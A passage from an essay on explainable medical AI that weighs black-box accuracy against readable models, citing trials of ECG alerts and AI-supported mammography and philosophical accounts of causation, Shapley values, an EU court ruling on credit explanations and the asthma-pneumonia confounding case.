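A readable model doesn't solve this problem, in London's view, because it also contains only associations. Someone who can follow its every step may even be tempted to use it for choices nobody has tested it on, such as which treatment to give. If readability helps so little, any loss of accuracy is hard to justify, because a less accurate model misses more illness and sends more healthy people for unnecessary tests. London writes that "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit makes up for this harm.

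Rudin's rule would forbid a black box only where a readable model performs as well, so her disagreement with London is about what to do when the black box predicts better.

London also asks for much more than a high AUC. He wants regulators to approve a model for particular tasks, as they approve a drug for particular illnesses. He wants developers to test the model on data from several settings and look for the conditions in which it fails. They should then compare it with ordinary care in a trial that measures something patients care about, and keep checking it after hospitals start using it.

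Some critics reject the comparison with drugs. Blackman and Veerapen quote one who points out that a doctor who prescribes lithium knows what she is weighing up, and might hesitate if few people of her patient's age or ethnicity had taken part in the trials. They reply that she can compare her patient with the people in a black box's training records in the same way. She can do this as long as the developers tell her who those people were.

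### Reliable processes and justified beliefs

Reliabilism is the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. The believer doesn't have to understand the process, just as people can trust their eyes without knowing optics. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply this view to medical AI. They argue that if a program nearly always calculates the right dose of chemotherapy, hospital staff are justified in believing its next answer.

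The staff still need some way to know that the program is reliable. Durán and Jongsma take four kinds of evidence from earlier work on computer simulations:

- Developers have compared the program's output with known solutions and with real data.
- They have checked that its results don't depend on some arbitrary simplification in the model.
- Similar methods have a known history of successes and failures.
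- Experts have judged the program and its results.

Durán and Jongsma doubt that an explanation could replace this evidence, though they accept explanations as additional evidence. If a second program explains the first, people need a reason to believe the second, which may be just as hard to follow. This worry is reasonable for LIME and SHAP, but it doesn't apply to the San Diego tree, which a doctor can read without a second program.

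The philosopher Thomas Grote, who supports readable models within limits, argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) that this version of reliabilism is too vague to use. Its formal definition implies only that a reliable system is more likely to be right next time than an unreliable one that has been lucky so far. A model that was right 55% of the time would beat a coin toss but wouldn't be accurate enough to choose a dose of chemotherapy. Durán and Jongsma don't say how accurate a model has to be, or what to do if the four kinds of evidence conflict. London's standard is easier to apply because it depends on whether a trial shows that patients did better.

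Durán and Jongsma also think a doctor can be justified in believing a prediction without being justified in acting on it. Suppose a model correctly warns that a premature baby is at increased risk of sepsis. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once. Others would wait for the first symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Both groups believe the model and want to keep the baby safe, so a more accurate model wouldn't settle their disagreement.

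### A trial of electrocardiogram alerts

*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports the kind of trial that London asks for. The trial used a neural network to predict patients' risk of death based on their electrocardiograms, which are tracings of the heart's electrical activity. It involved 39 doctors and 15,965 patients at two hospitals in Taiwan, and randomly selected which patients' doctors would receive the network's reports. A report came with a warning if the patient's risk score was higher than that of 95% of a reference population.

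Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference of 7 deaths per 1,000 patients. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which patients in the two groups died, was 0.83, so the alerts cut the death rate by 17%. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.70 to 0.99, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 30%.

Most of the benefit went to patients with high-risk electrocardiograms, whose hazard ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.90). The cardiologist Eric Topol calculated that the alerts saved 7 lives for every 100 of these patients, a result he calls as good as or better than the most effective medical treatments (*When medical AI is lifesaving*). About a tenth of hospital patients score above the threshold for an alert. Saving 7 in 100 of them would save 0.7 in 100 of all patients, which is the whole difference between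 the two groups, as we would expect if the alerts were responsible.

Lin and colleagues couldn't fully explain how the alerts saved lives, much as nobody could explain for most of the twentieth century how aspirin worked. High-risk patients in the alert group received more intensive care, and 0.2% of them died of heart problems, compared with 2.4% in the control group. That difference accounts for only about 2 of the 7 lives saved per 100. In the control group, patients with high scores were also more likely to die of cancer or sepsis, so the network seems to detect severe illness in general. Perhaps the warnings simply made doctors look again at patients who were sicker than they appeared.

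The network is a black box in both of Rudin's senses. Nobody can follow its calculations, and its developers have published the training code but not the trained weights, which they regard as proprietary. A computer manufacturer has a licence to use the network, and many of the trial's authors could profit from sales outside Taiwan's military hospitals.

The trial compared alerts with no alerts, so it doesn't show that a hospital needs a black box to get this benefit. The network's scores rose with age, heart rate and the Modified Early Warning Score, a simple point score for hospital patients. Warnings based on a readable score might have saved as many lives, or fewer. Finding out would have required a third group of patients whose doctors received those warnings instead. The result supports London's claim that doctors can have good reason to use a model nobody can explain, but it doesn't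 test Rudin's claim that they don't need one.

Few other trials have measured deaths in this way. None of the 88 randomised trials of medical AI that Topol had just reviewed had reducing deaths as its main aim. In a more recent review, *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, the Taiwanese trial is still the only one with a mortality benefit as its primary outcome.

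A similar trial, *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, was less encouraging. Doctors received alerts about hospital patients whose hearts probably pumped too weakly. Deaths were about the same with alerts (4.3%) and without them (4.5%), and the hazard ratio was 1.00 (0.84 to 1.17). Doctors ordered heart ultrasounds for about 17% of patients in both groups, so the alerts may not have reduced deaths because they did little to change care.

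### A trial of breast screening

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each woman's mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared this with AI-supported reading in a randomised trial of almost 106,000 women. The software assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

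The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 women compared with 93. The researchers had set out to show that AI-supported screening was no worse by this measure, and they succeeded.

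Screening with AI also found 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, according to epocrates. In both groups, 98.5% of the women without cancer were correctly cleared, so AI did not raise the rate of false alarms. At these rates, AI-supported screening would find about 67 more cancers for every 1,000 women with the disease. If a health service rejected the software because nobody could follow its calculations, screening would miss those cancers.

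The trial doesn't show that the software could work alone, because at least one radiologist read every scan. Blackman and Veerapen think that critics of black boxes often object to unexplained predictions when they are really worried about computers making decisions by themselves. It will also take longer to find out whether detecting these cancers earlier saves lives.

### Whether a good result will last

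Grote's main objection to London is that drug trial results apply to new hospitals more reliably than a model's test results do. If a drug trial included enough patients of the relevant kinds, doctors usually expect similar results in their own hospitals. But a model may fail at another hospital in the same city because the staff there label records differently, use other cameras or treat different patients.

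Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease had this problem. *Putting explainable AI in context* (Theunissen and Browning, 2022) reports that the system was about 90% accurate on sharp, well-lit photographs. Real clinics produced many photographs that were dark, blurred or off centre. The system did much worse on these or couldn't read them at all, and it became a burden to the nurses who had to use it.

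London could reply that this shows the need for better tests, which he also wants. Google wouldn't have learned from an explanation of the system's predictions that the lighting in a clinic in Thailand was poor. Explanations are more useful for another kind of failure that Grote describes, in which models seemed to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays but relied on text printed on the images or the position of the patient's shoulders. Developers can find such mistakes, like the reliance on snow behind the wolves, by checking explanations before a trial, even if doctors never see them.

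Repeating the trial everywhere isn't practical either. The Taiwanese researchers needed almost 16,000 patients to detect the benefit of their alerts, and even then the confidence interval only just excluded no effect. Another hospital could check the network's AUC and calibration on its own records fairly easily, but it would still have to assume that its doctors would respond to the warnings as the Taiwanese doctors did.

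Even at one hospital, a test result can go out of date. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals adopted a model from Epic that predicted which patients would rapidly get worse, although nobody had tested it independently. Theunissen and Browning consider adopting it defensible while doctors knew very little about the disease. Eight months later, the virus had changed, doctors had better treatments and a much wider range of people were falling ill, but the model was the same. They argue that by then hospitals should no longer have relied on it without an independent test.

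Knowing how a device works doesn't remove the need to test it. A pulse oximeter measures the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through a finger. The principle is simple, but the device often overestimates oxygen in people with darker skin, so they can look healthier than they are. Its developers had tested it mostly on white people, and a study published in late 2020 highlighted how large the errors could be.

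Repeated checks also get harder to interpret if a model is useful. When doctors respond to a warning by saving a patient, the prediction looks like a mistake. If a hospital recalibrated the model on those patients, it would give similar patients lower risk scores and might stop warning doctors about them.

### What doctors do with an accurate prediction

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard argue in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (2022) that London is too quick to assume that accurate predictions will make patients healthier. Doctors have to decide what to do with a prediction, and people often reject advice from an algorithm even after seeing it perform well. This tendency, which psychologists call algorithm aversion, is most common among experts in the subject, people who have seen the algorithm make a mistake, and people who find it opaque.

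A more accurate model could therefore help fewer patients. Suppose 100 patients on a ward are about to get worse, and the hospital has to choose between two models.

| | Black box | Readable model |
|---|---|---|
| Patients it flags | 90 | 80 |
| Share of warnings doctors act on | 60% | 75% |
| Patients who get help in time | 54 | 60 |

In this invented case, the readable model is better if doctors act on more than 67.5% of its warnings. Hatherley and colleagues conclude that automatically preferring the more accurate black box could itself be a lethal prejudice. They also point out that accuracy isn't every doctor's main concern. In one study, some pathologists only wanted software to show them suspicious areas of an image, which they would then examine themselves.

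The argument depends on the second row of the table, but Hatherley and colleagues give no figures for it. They wrote before the two trials described above, when they could point to a lack of evidence that even very accurate medical AI had helped patients. The results of those trials reflected how doctors responded to the warnings, and in Taiwan enough doctors acted on the black box's warnings to reduce deaths. London's standard also addresses this objection, because a trial that measures deaths includes patients whose doctors ignored a warning. If a readable model saved more lives in a direct comparison, London would have no reason to oppose it.

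Patients may also be less averse to black boxes than doctors are. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which members of citizens' juries were less likely to put interpretability ahead of accuracy in healthcare than in other fields.

Doctors have a harder problem when they disagree with the model. Suppose a doctor puts her patient's risk of death at 5% and the black box puts it at 23%. She can't tell whether the model detected something she missed or made an error, and she can infer little about this patient from its average accuracy. Grote raises this as an objection to London, though he notes that drug trials have the same weakness, since they measure average effects.

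### What patients are owed

Several papers in Blackman and Veerapen's review argue that patients can't give informed consent if nobody can explain the prediction behind their treatment. Their opponents answer that consent has always required an understanding of the risks and benefits, not of the mechanism. Blackman and Veerapen add that doctors already diagnose "idiopathic" illnesses, which have no known cause, and nobody thinks these patients are unable to consent to treatment.

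This seems right, but patients do need some information. Theunissen and Browning describe a friend of one of them who had been through gruelling chemotherapy and had her cancer removed. Her doctors told her that, according to an AI system, another round would make the cancer much less likely to return. The doctors couldn't say how its developers had trained it, which cancers it was most reliable for or when anyone had last tested it. They still pushed her to accept the treatment, although she worried about how miserable it would make her. Durán and Jongsma would blame the lack of choice. They want such systems to rank several suitable treatments, so that doctors and patients can discuss them.

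Accuracy is a weaker defence when patients compete for care. If two patients need a hospital's only intensive-care bed, the one who doesn't get it may reasonably ask why. *"Just" accuracy?* argues that fair procedures for allocating scarce care require explainable AI. Blackman and Veerapen reply that patients can still question and appeal a decision if a person makes it with the model's help. But if that person just follows the score, the patient has only the score to appeal against.

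The editorial *Data-intensive medicine and healthcare* reports an argument by Pierce and others that accuracy is enough for treating today's patient, but that a causal explanation could help researchers improve care for future patients.

### Explaining the institution instead of the output

Theunissen and Browning propose that developers and hospitals explain why a model deserves to be used, instead of explaining each prediction. They call this an institutional explanation. It would cover what the developers were trying to achieve, which patients they trained and tested the model on, how doctors took part in the design, and how often someone will check that the model still works.

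They compare this with the consent form that a patient signs before surgery. The form is useful only because she already trusts a system of long training, examinations, licences and professional oversight, and it doesn't itself make her trust the surgeon. Similarly, they argue, an accuracy score or a chart of important features means little to a doctor who has no reason to trust the people who produced it.

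From an institutional explanation of the Taiwanese alerts, a doctor might learn that the network issues alerts for roughly one hospital patient in ten and that fewer patients died with the alerts in a randomised trial at two hospitals. She would also learn that nobody knows exactly why fewer died, that no trial has compared the alerts with a readable score, and that some of the researchers could profit from them. She wouldn't learn why the network gave her own patient a high score, but she could judge how closely the trial resembled her own hospital, which she needs to know before relying on its result.

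An obvious weakness of the proposal is that the institution writes its own explanation. A company that sells a secret model has good reason to leave out the hospitals where the model failed. A doctor can check a decision tree or a counterfactual explanation herself, but to check an institutional explanation she needs someone outside the company who has access to the model, patients to test it on and permission to publish the results.

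## What would count as a cause-and-effect account of an output

A doctor who can read a decision tree may not always know why it gave its output. Suppose a man of 70 has sinus tachycardia and his systolic pressure fell to 85. The San Diego tree classifies him as high risk at its first question, because his pressure was 91 or less. If the doctor changes the pressure to 100, the tree still classifies him as high risk, now because of his age and sinus tachycardia.

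| Change to the man's record | Tree's output |
|---|---|
| Pressure 100 | High risk |
| Age 60 | High risk |
| Normal heartbeat | High risk |
| Age 60 and normal heartbeat | High risk |
| Pressure 100 and age 60 | Low risk |
| Pressure 100 and normal heartbeat | Low risk |

No single change to the patient's findings would make the decision tree classify him as low risk. Philosophers call a result like this overdetermined, because more than one set of his findings would have been enough to produce it. The doctor can see every line of the tree and still not know whether low blood pressure caused the output.

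Her question is about the tree, not the man's heart, but the answer still depends on what she means by a cause.

### Deriving the output from a rule

The philosophers Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, held that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and the facts of the situation. In one of their examples, someone plunges a thermometer into hot water, and the mercury drops briefly before it rises. The glass warms and expands first, which gives the mercury more room. Then the mercury warms too, and it expands more than glass does. Anyone who knew these laws and the facts about the thermometer could have worked out both movements in advance. They set four conditions:

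- The description of the event must follow logically from the laws and facts.
- The deduction must need at least one general law.
- Observation or experiment must be able to test the laws and facts.
- The laws and facts must all be true.

If we treat the tree's rules as laws, we can deduce the man's result from his pressure. It was 85, and the tree classifies everyone with a pressure of 91 or less as high risk. We can also deduce the result from his age and tachycardia. He is 70, and the tree classifies everyone over 62.5 with tachycardia as high risk, whatever their pressure. This second deduction also meets all four conditions, although the program stopped before checking his age.

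The conditions also allow irrelevant facts. For example, the tree classifies everyone who has low pressure and arrives on a Tuesday as high risk. If the man arrived on a Tuesday, his result follows from that rule too.

A black box can pass this test as easily as the tree. A neural network's weights and the patient's features together imply the network's exact output, so every output of a published network already has an explanation of this kind. Hempel and Oppenheim thought that explanation and prediction had the same logical form and differed only in whether the deduction came before or after the event. A computer can carry out the deduction, and the doctor will still not know which of the patient's findings mattered.

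### Asking what would change the output

Outside computing, too, something can predict an event without explaining it. A falling barometer is a good sign that a storm is coming, but it doesn't cause the storm. Low air pressure causes both. Moving the needle by hand wouldn't change the weather.

The philosopher James Woodward builds his account of causes on this difference. Roughly, a cause is something you could change in order to change the result. The change must be what he calls an intervention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, an intervention must override whatever normally sets the suspected cause, and it must affect the result only through that cause. Giving patients a drug can fail the second condition, because some may feel better just from having taken a pill.

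Typing 100 in place of 85 is an almost perfect intervention on the tree's input, because it changes no other entry. Giving the man fluids would not be, because the fluids might slow his heart as well as raise his blood pressure, which would change two inputs.

Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, say that an explanation consists of some values X₁ to Xₙ, a formula Y = g(X₁, …, Xₙ), and the result that the formula gives. The formula has to give the right answer for at least some interventions that would change the result. It doesn't have to be a law, as it would in Hempel's otherwise similar deductive account. Their example formula adds up the effects of water and fertiliser on a plant's height. Within limits, it gives the height the plant would have reached with more water, though it fails if a gardener pours on a whole season's water on the last day.

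The tree stops at the same question for the man of 70 as for the man of 58 from an earlier section, whose pressure fell to 84, so a doctor reads the same reason for both. She might take this to mean that the output is high risk if the pressure is 91 or less, and low risk otherwise. That is true for the man of 58, whom the tree would rate low risk at a pressure of 100, but not for the man of 70.

The whole tree gives the right answer for both men and for any change to their records. Hitchcock and Woodward would call it a deeper explanation than the short rule because it includes age and heartbeat, which the rule leaves out. They make the same comparison between Galileo's law of falling bodies, which works near the surface of the Earth, and Newton's laws, which include the planet's mass and radius and so also work on Mars. On this view, the best explanation of the man's output is the entire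 tree and his three findings. That is manageable when the tree has three questions, but nobody could take in the deepest explanation of a formula with 4,456 terms, like the hospital readmission model.

### How often no single change is enough

Point scores can be overdetermined too. On the 15-variable intensive-care card, the 71-year-old woman had ten findings that added up to 56 points. Suppose her hospital's alarm goes off at a certain total, and a doctor tries to learn which finding triggered it by replacing the findings one at a time with values that score no points.

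| Alarm goes off at | Risk at that total | Single findings that would have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| 55 points | 22% | Any of the ten |
| 47 points | 10% | Only her unplanned admission (12 points) |
| 40 points | 5% | None |

When the alarm is set at 40 points, preventing it takes two changes, and six different pairs would work. Her score is the same in every row, but the rows differ in how far it is past the cut-off. The further past the cut-off a patient is, the less likely it is that changing any one finding would have prevented the alarm. The sickest patients' alarms will therefore tend to be the hardest to explain in a sentence.

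The difficulty disappears if the doctor asks about the exact number. Changing any of the ten findings would have changed the woman's risk of 23.5%, so all ten are causes of it. That answer is correct, but it doesn't much help someone who wants to know what stands out about her.

### High risk rather than what?

A doctor who asks why a patient is at high risk usually has some alternative in mind. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed what philosophers and psychologists know about everyday explanation. One of his main findings is that people ask why one thing happened rather than another. He uses the terms of the philosopher Peter Lipton (not the Lipton whose three grades of readability appeared earlier), who called what happened the "fact" and the alternative the "foil". For example, "because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving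 it shut, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot was a reason to do either.

A foil usually makes the answer shorter. If a program labels a picture as a beetle rather than a spider, pointing out that the animal has six legs is enough. Flies also have six legs, but the answer only has to rule out spiders. The San Diego tree, however, has only two outputs, so "why high risk rather than low risk?" means the same as "why high risk rather than not?" According to Miller, Peter Lipton showed that answering a question of that form still requires giving all the causes.

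The doctor can do better by comparing the man with himself at an earlier time. Suppose the hospital reruns the tree during the day. At noon the man was at low risk, because his lowest pressure so far was 110 and his heartbeat was normal. His pressure fell to 85 at three, and he developed tachycardia at five. If the doctor asks at six why he is at high risk now but wasn't at noon, the answer is that his pressure fell. But if the tachycardia had started at three and his pressure had fallen at five, the tachycardia would have put him at high risk, and the fall in pressure would have made no difference to the output. The tree would still stop at the pressure question at six, so a doctor who relied on it to explain the change since noon would wrongly blame the fall in pressure.

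She could also compare him with another patient, such as a woman of 70 with a pressure of 120 and a normal heartbeat. The two differ in pressure and heartbeat, and either difference would have been enough to put him at high risk. Every low-risk patient differs from him in at least two of the three findings, so no such comparison can single out his pressure as the cause.

### Which finding did the work

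Pressure, age and heartbeat all affect the tree's results in general. The doctor may want to know which of them produced the 70-year-old man's result, much as a court may want to know which of two drivers caused a crash. Lawyers often ask whether the harm would have happened "but for" what the defendant did. All three findings fail that test in this man's case, so by that test his result would have no cause.

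The computer scientists Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, set out to repair the test, and Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, later simplified their definition. In his version, a fact or group of facts is an actual cause of an outcome if:

1. The facts and the outcome both occurred.
2. Changing the facts would have prevented the outcome, if we hold some of the other facts (or none) exactly as they were.
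3. No smaller part of the group meets the first two conditions.

Without the third condition, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would together count as a cause of a forest fire. The condition also removes the Tuesday from the rule about arrivals.

Let H stand for a high-risk output, L for low pressure, A for being over 62.5 and T for tachycardia. The tree's outputs follow the rule

H = L or (A and T)

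Changing L, A or T alone doesn't change H, but changing L together with either A or T does. The man's low pressure and age together are therefore one actual cause of his result, and his low pressure and tachycardia together are another. Halpern would call each of the three findings "part of a cause".

The original 2001 definition and its 2005 revision let us suppose that other facts had been different. If the man had been 60, raising his blood pressure would have made him low risk, so his low blood pressure is a cause by itself. If his blood pressure had been 100, making him younger or slowing his heart would have made him low risk, so his age and his tachycardia are also causes by themselves.

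Supposing things this freely can lead to mistakes. Another man of 70 might have low pressure but a normal heartbeat. His age would have nothing to do with his result, but the 2001 definition would count it as a cause, because it would have mattered if he had had tachycardia and normal pressure. Halpern discusses a case with the same structure, in which a prisoner will die if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and fires his own. A loads B's gun, but B doesn't shoot and C does. By the 2001 definition, A still helped to cause the death. The 2005 version was a response to this example.

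The rule for H leaves out the order of the questions. Halpern shows why that might matter with the story of Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's would have shattered it a moment later, but people still say that Suzy broke the bottle. To get this answer, Halpern adds facts about whose rock hit. For the tree, we can add a fact S, which is true if the program goes on to the later questions and the answer to both is yes:

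H = L or S

S = (not L) and A and T

For the man of 70, S was false because the program stopped at the first question. If we hold S false and change his pressure to 100, the output becomes low risk. His low pressure is now the only cause, which matches the reason the doctor reads off the tree. But no patient's record could produce this situation, because the later questions would put a man of 70 with normal pressure and tachycardia at high risk. The calculation therefore identifies the part of the program that produced the output, but not what the doctor could have entered to get a different one.

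Another tree could test age first, then heartbeat if the patient is over 62.5, and pressure only if those results don't determine the classification. It would classify every patient exactly as the San Diego tree does. For the man of 70 it would stop after the heartbeat test, and by the same reasoning the causes would be his age and his tachycardia, but not his pressure. LIME and SHAP can't distinguish these two trees, but anyone who reads them can, which is an advantage of readable models. The reader still has to decide whether the order of the tests matters to her. It matters to a programmer looking for a bug, but probably not to a patient who wants to know what would have made him low risk.

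Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, accept that judgements of actual causation are "subjective" in that they depend on which facts someone chose to include. But two people who agree on those facts and on a definition of actual causation can calculate the answer and check each other's work. They have to state both choices to do this, and a reason like "because pressure was 91 or less" leaves them out.

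### Patients who could not exist

All these accounts involve changing some inputs and leaving others alone. That works for the San Diego tree because a patient can have almost any combination of age, lowest blood pressure and heartbeat. But many models have inputs that can't vary independently. One patient in the readmission model had 19 hospital stays in the last year, 10 of them in the last six months. If a doctor changes the 19 to a 5 and leaves the 10 alone, she describes a patient who can't exist. The model will still calculate a risk, but its training records included no patient like that, so the result may be nonsense.

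The same problem arises with the claim that the Moon's gravity causes the tides. It may be physically impossible to change the Moon's pull on the sea without disturbing the tides in some other way, because anything massive enough to shift the Moon would have its own pull. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Woodward's view that the claim still makes sense, because we can use Newton's theory to work out what would happen if only the Moon's pull were different.

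A model's formula determines an output even for a patient who could not exist, so changing one count by itself is a legitimate way to find out what the model's calculation depends on. To tell a patient what would have lowered her predicted risk, the doctor should instead change all the overlapping counts together, to values a real person could have.

### Two kinds of Shapley value

A program that calculates Shapley values must make this choice thousands of times. It can fill in the features it leaves out from matching patients, which gives conditional Shapley values, or from all patients, which gives interventional ones. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues that only interventional values show what made a model give its output.

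Suppose we cut the San Diego tree down to its first question, so that it ignores heartbeat. In an invented ward of 100 patients, 20 have low blood pressure, 32 have tachycardia, and 16 have both. The 70-year-old man has both.

| Known about the patient | Average output, matching patients | Average output, all patients |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Low pressure | 1 | 1 |
| Tachycardia | 0.5 | 0.2 |
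| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of low pressure** | **0.65** | **0.8** |
| **Shapley value of tachycardia** | **0.15** | **0** |

Tachycardia gets 0.15 in the conditional version even though the shortened tree never uses it, because low pressure is more common among patients with tachycardia than in the ward as a whole.

Janzing and colleagues think this confuses the patient with the computer. The man's real heartbeat and real pressure affect each other or have causes in common. The entries in the computer are separate, and anyone can change one and leave the other. The entries are what cause the output, so an intervention should set some of them and let the rest vary as they normally do:

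E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

E means an average, Y is the output, S is the set of entries we fix, and R is the rest. Pearl's "do" notation means that we set the values of S rather than just observe them. The right-hand side is the average over all patients, whether or not their own entries match the values we set. Calculating it requires no knowledge of how hearts work.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP using matching patients but, because that is difficult to compute, used all patients as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues conclude that SHAP should have been defined using all patients. They wrote their paper partly to stop other researchers from trying to improve SHAP by following the original definition more closely.

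Their argument seems right for the question of what made the model give its output, but interventional values depend on the model's outputs for patients who can't exist. Two neural networks could give the same output for every possible patient, and so have identical conditional values, but still have different interventional values because their outputs differ for impossible patients.

Conditional values are also useful because they measure how much knowing one fact about a person helps predict the output she will get. An auditor might want to measure this for race and a lender's model, even if the model doesn't use race. But it would be a mistake to report the result as the reason the model rejected a loan application. Rudin thinks ProPublica made the same kind of mistake with COMPAS.

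*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes another version, which takes into account how the features affect one another in the world. If low blood pressure causes tachycardia in the invented ward, changing a patient's heart rate would not affect his blood pressure, and tachycardia gets 0. If tachycardia lowers blood pressure instead, changing his heart rate would affect the output through his blood pressure, and tachycardia gets 0.15. The ward's records are the same in both cases, so somebody has to supply the medical knowledge. The resulting values combine the effects of the tree with those of the body. They may suit a doctor who wants both, but she can't tell from them which part of the credit comes from the tree.

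### What makes an explanation satisfying

Miller found that people rarely expect an explanation to list every cause. They pick out one or two, often the unusual ones, and tend to find an explanation more believable if it mentions fewer causes. They also find causes more satisfying than statistics. He insists that showing people a chain of causes doesn't by itself explain anything, because most people couldn't interpret it. The explainer has to consider what the listener already believes and which part puzzles her.

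The answer also has to be at the right level. Miller illustrates this with Aristotle's four kinds of cause. A pen contains ink because its material doesn't leak, because containing ink is what makes it a pen, because somebody filled it, or because people need ink to write. Similarly, the man got his result because his pressure was below the tree's cut-off, because a nurse took a reading of 85 and entered it, and because the statisticians who built the tree gave more weight to missed deaths than to false alarms. A doctor who suspects a faulty blood-pressure cuff needs to hear about the reading. The man himself might be most relieved to hear about the weighting, because it means he may still be likely to survive.

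These demands can conflict with the truth. Miller notes that if the aim is to win people's trust, a convincing explanation may serve better than the one most likely to be correct. Hempel and Oppenheim set a stricter standard, under which an explanation that turns out to rest on something false was never correct, however good the evidence for it once looked.

The feeling of understanding is a poor guide to whether an explanation is good. Psychologists call people's tendency to think they understand everyday things, such as zips, until they have to explain step by step how one works the "illusion of explanatory depth". A doctor can easily make this mistake with the San Diego tree. She reads that the man is at high risk because his pressure was 91 or less and thinks there is nothing more to know, but she may be unable to say what the output would be at 100.

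Hitchcock and Woodward call this a what-if-things-had-been-different question. Such questions test an explanation better than asking doctors whether they liked it, because the doctors' answers can be checked against the tree. They may also be a better way to teach. Miller cites evidence that trying to explain something can improve people's understanding even when they don't arrive at the right explanation. A hospital could ask its doctors to predict the output for a few patients with altered details before showing them any reasons.

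### A court's answer

European courts have had to decide what counts as an explanation in practice. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given equal weight to certain facts about her and sent her a score that indicated very good credit, which could hardly explain the refusal.

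An Austrian court ruled that this wasn't enough, but Vienna's city authorities declined to enforce the ruling. When she challenged their refusal, another court appointed an expert, who thought she should get her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's account. That court then asked the EU's highest court what the law required.

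In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a woman whose credit had been assessed automatically had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is sufficiently concise and intelligible. The company couldn't use the complexity of its calculations as an excuse for not explaining them. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent different data would have changed the result.

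In philosophical terms, the Court rejected Hempel's deduction as an explanation for the public but was willing to accept something like Woodward's account. It reasoned that people have a right to contest these decisions and can't do so unless they understand them. The words "actually applied" also in effect require the explanation to be faithful. If the company's real assessment differed from the one it had described to her, the company had to explain the difference.

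The Court also ruled that a company can't refuse just by calling its formula a trade secret. It has to show the protected material to a regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law that generally denied access in such cases was incompatible with EU law. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that people must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how.

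The ruling gives companies a reason to prefer readable models, though it doesn't require them. The San Diego tree is also a formula, but it is short enough that handing it over might well count as an explanation. The right to an explanation would not apply in many medical cases, because it covers only fully automated decisions, and a doctor who considers the tree's output along with everything else she knows is making the decision herself.

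The Court did not specify which different data a company should describe, and overdetermined cases show how much that choice matters. Suppose a lender's model works like the San Diego tree, and an applicant is in the same position as the man of 70. The lender could truthfully tell her, for each item of her data, that changing it alone would have made no difference. This would not help her contest the decision or get a different one next time. To find the changes that matter, the lender would have to try changing several items at once. With 46 features, as in the pneumonia model, there would be 15,180 groups of three to try if no pair was enough.

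## When an accurate prediction misleads about treatment

A doctor may know exactly which findings produced a prediction and still not know how to treat the patient. Most models predict what will happen to a patient if doctors keep treating similar patients as they did in the past, but the doctor wants to know how the outcome would differ between treatments. In the pneumonia project described earlier, where a program learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, these two questions had very different answers.

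### The asthma pattern in numbers

Suppose a hospital treated 1,000 pneumonia patients, 100 of whom had asthma. The patients with asthma had a 30% risk of death without intensive care and a 5% risk with it, and all of them received it. The other 900 received the usual care, and 10% of them died. A model trained on these records correctly predicts a 5% risk of death for patients with asthma and a 10% risk for everyone else.

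To save beds, the hospital then decides to treat patients at home if their predicted risk is below 8%. It sends home only the patients with asthma. Of the next 100 patients with asthma, about 30 die instead of 5.

| | Patients with asthma | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate in the records | 5% | 10% |
| Model's prediction | 5% | 10% |
| Prediction without the asthma term | Just under 10% | Just under 10% |
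| Death rate without intensive care | 30% | 10% |

Caruana and colleagues suggest deleting the asthma term as one possible repair. The model then predicts about the same risk for patients with asthma as for everyone else, which is still only a third of the risk they would face at home. That prediction would keep them in hospital under the 8% rule, but in a model with more features, a young patient with asthma and no other problems could easily fall below the cut-off.

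Changing the asthma term so that it raises the predicted risk would be better, but the records don't show how much to raise it. Every patient with asthma received intensive care, so the records would be the same whether the death rate without it were 8% or 60%. More records from the same hospital would only confirm the 5% death rate with intensive care.

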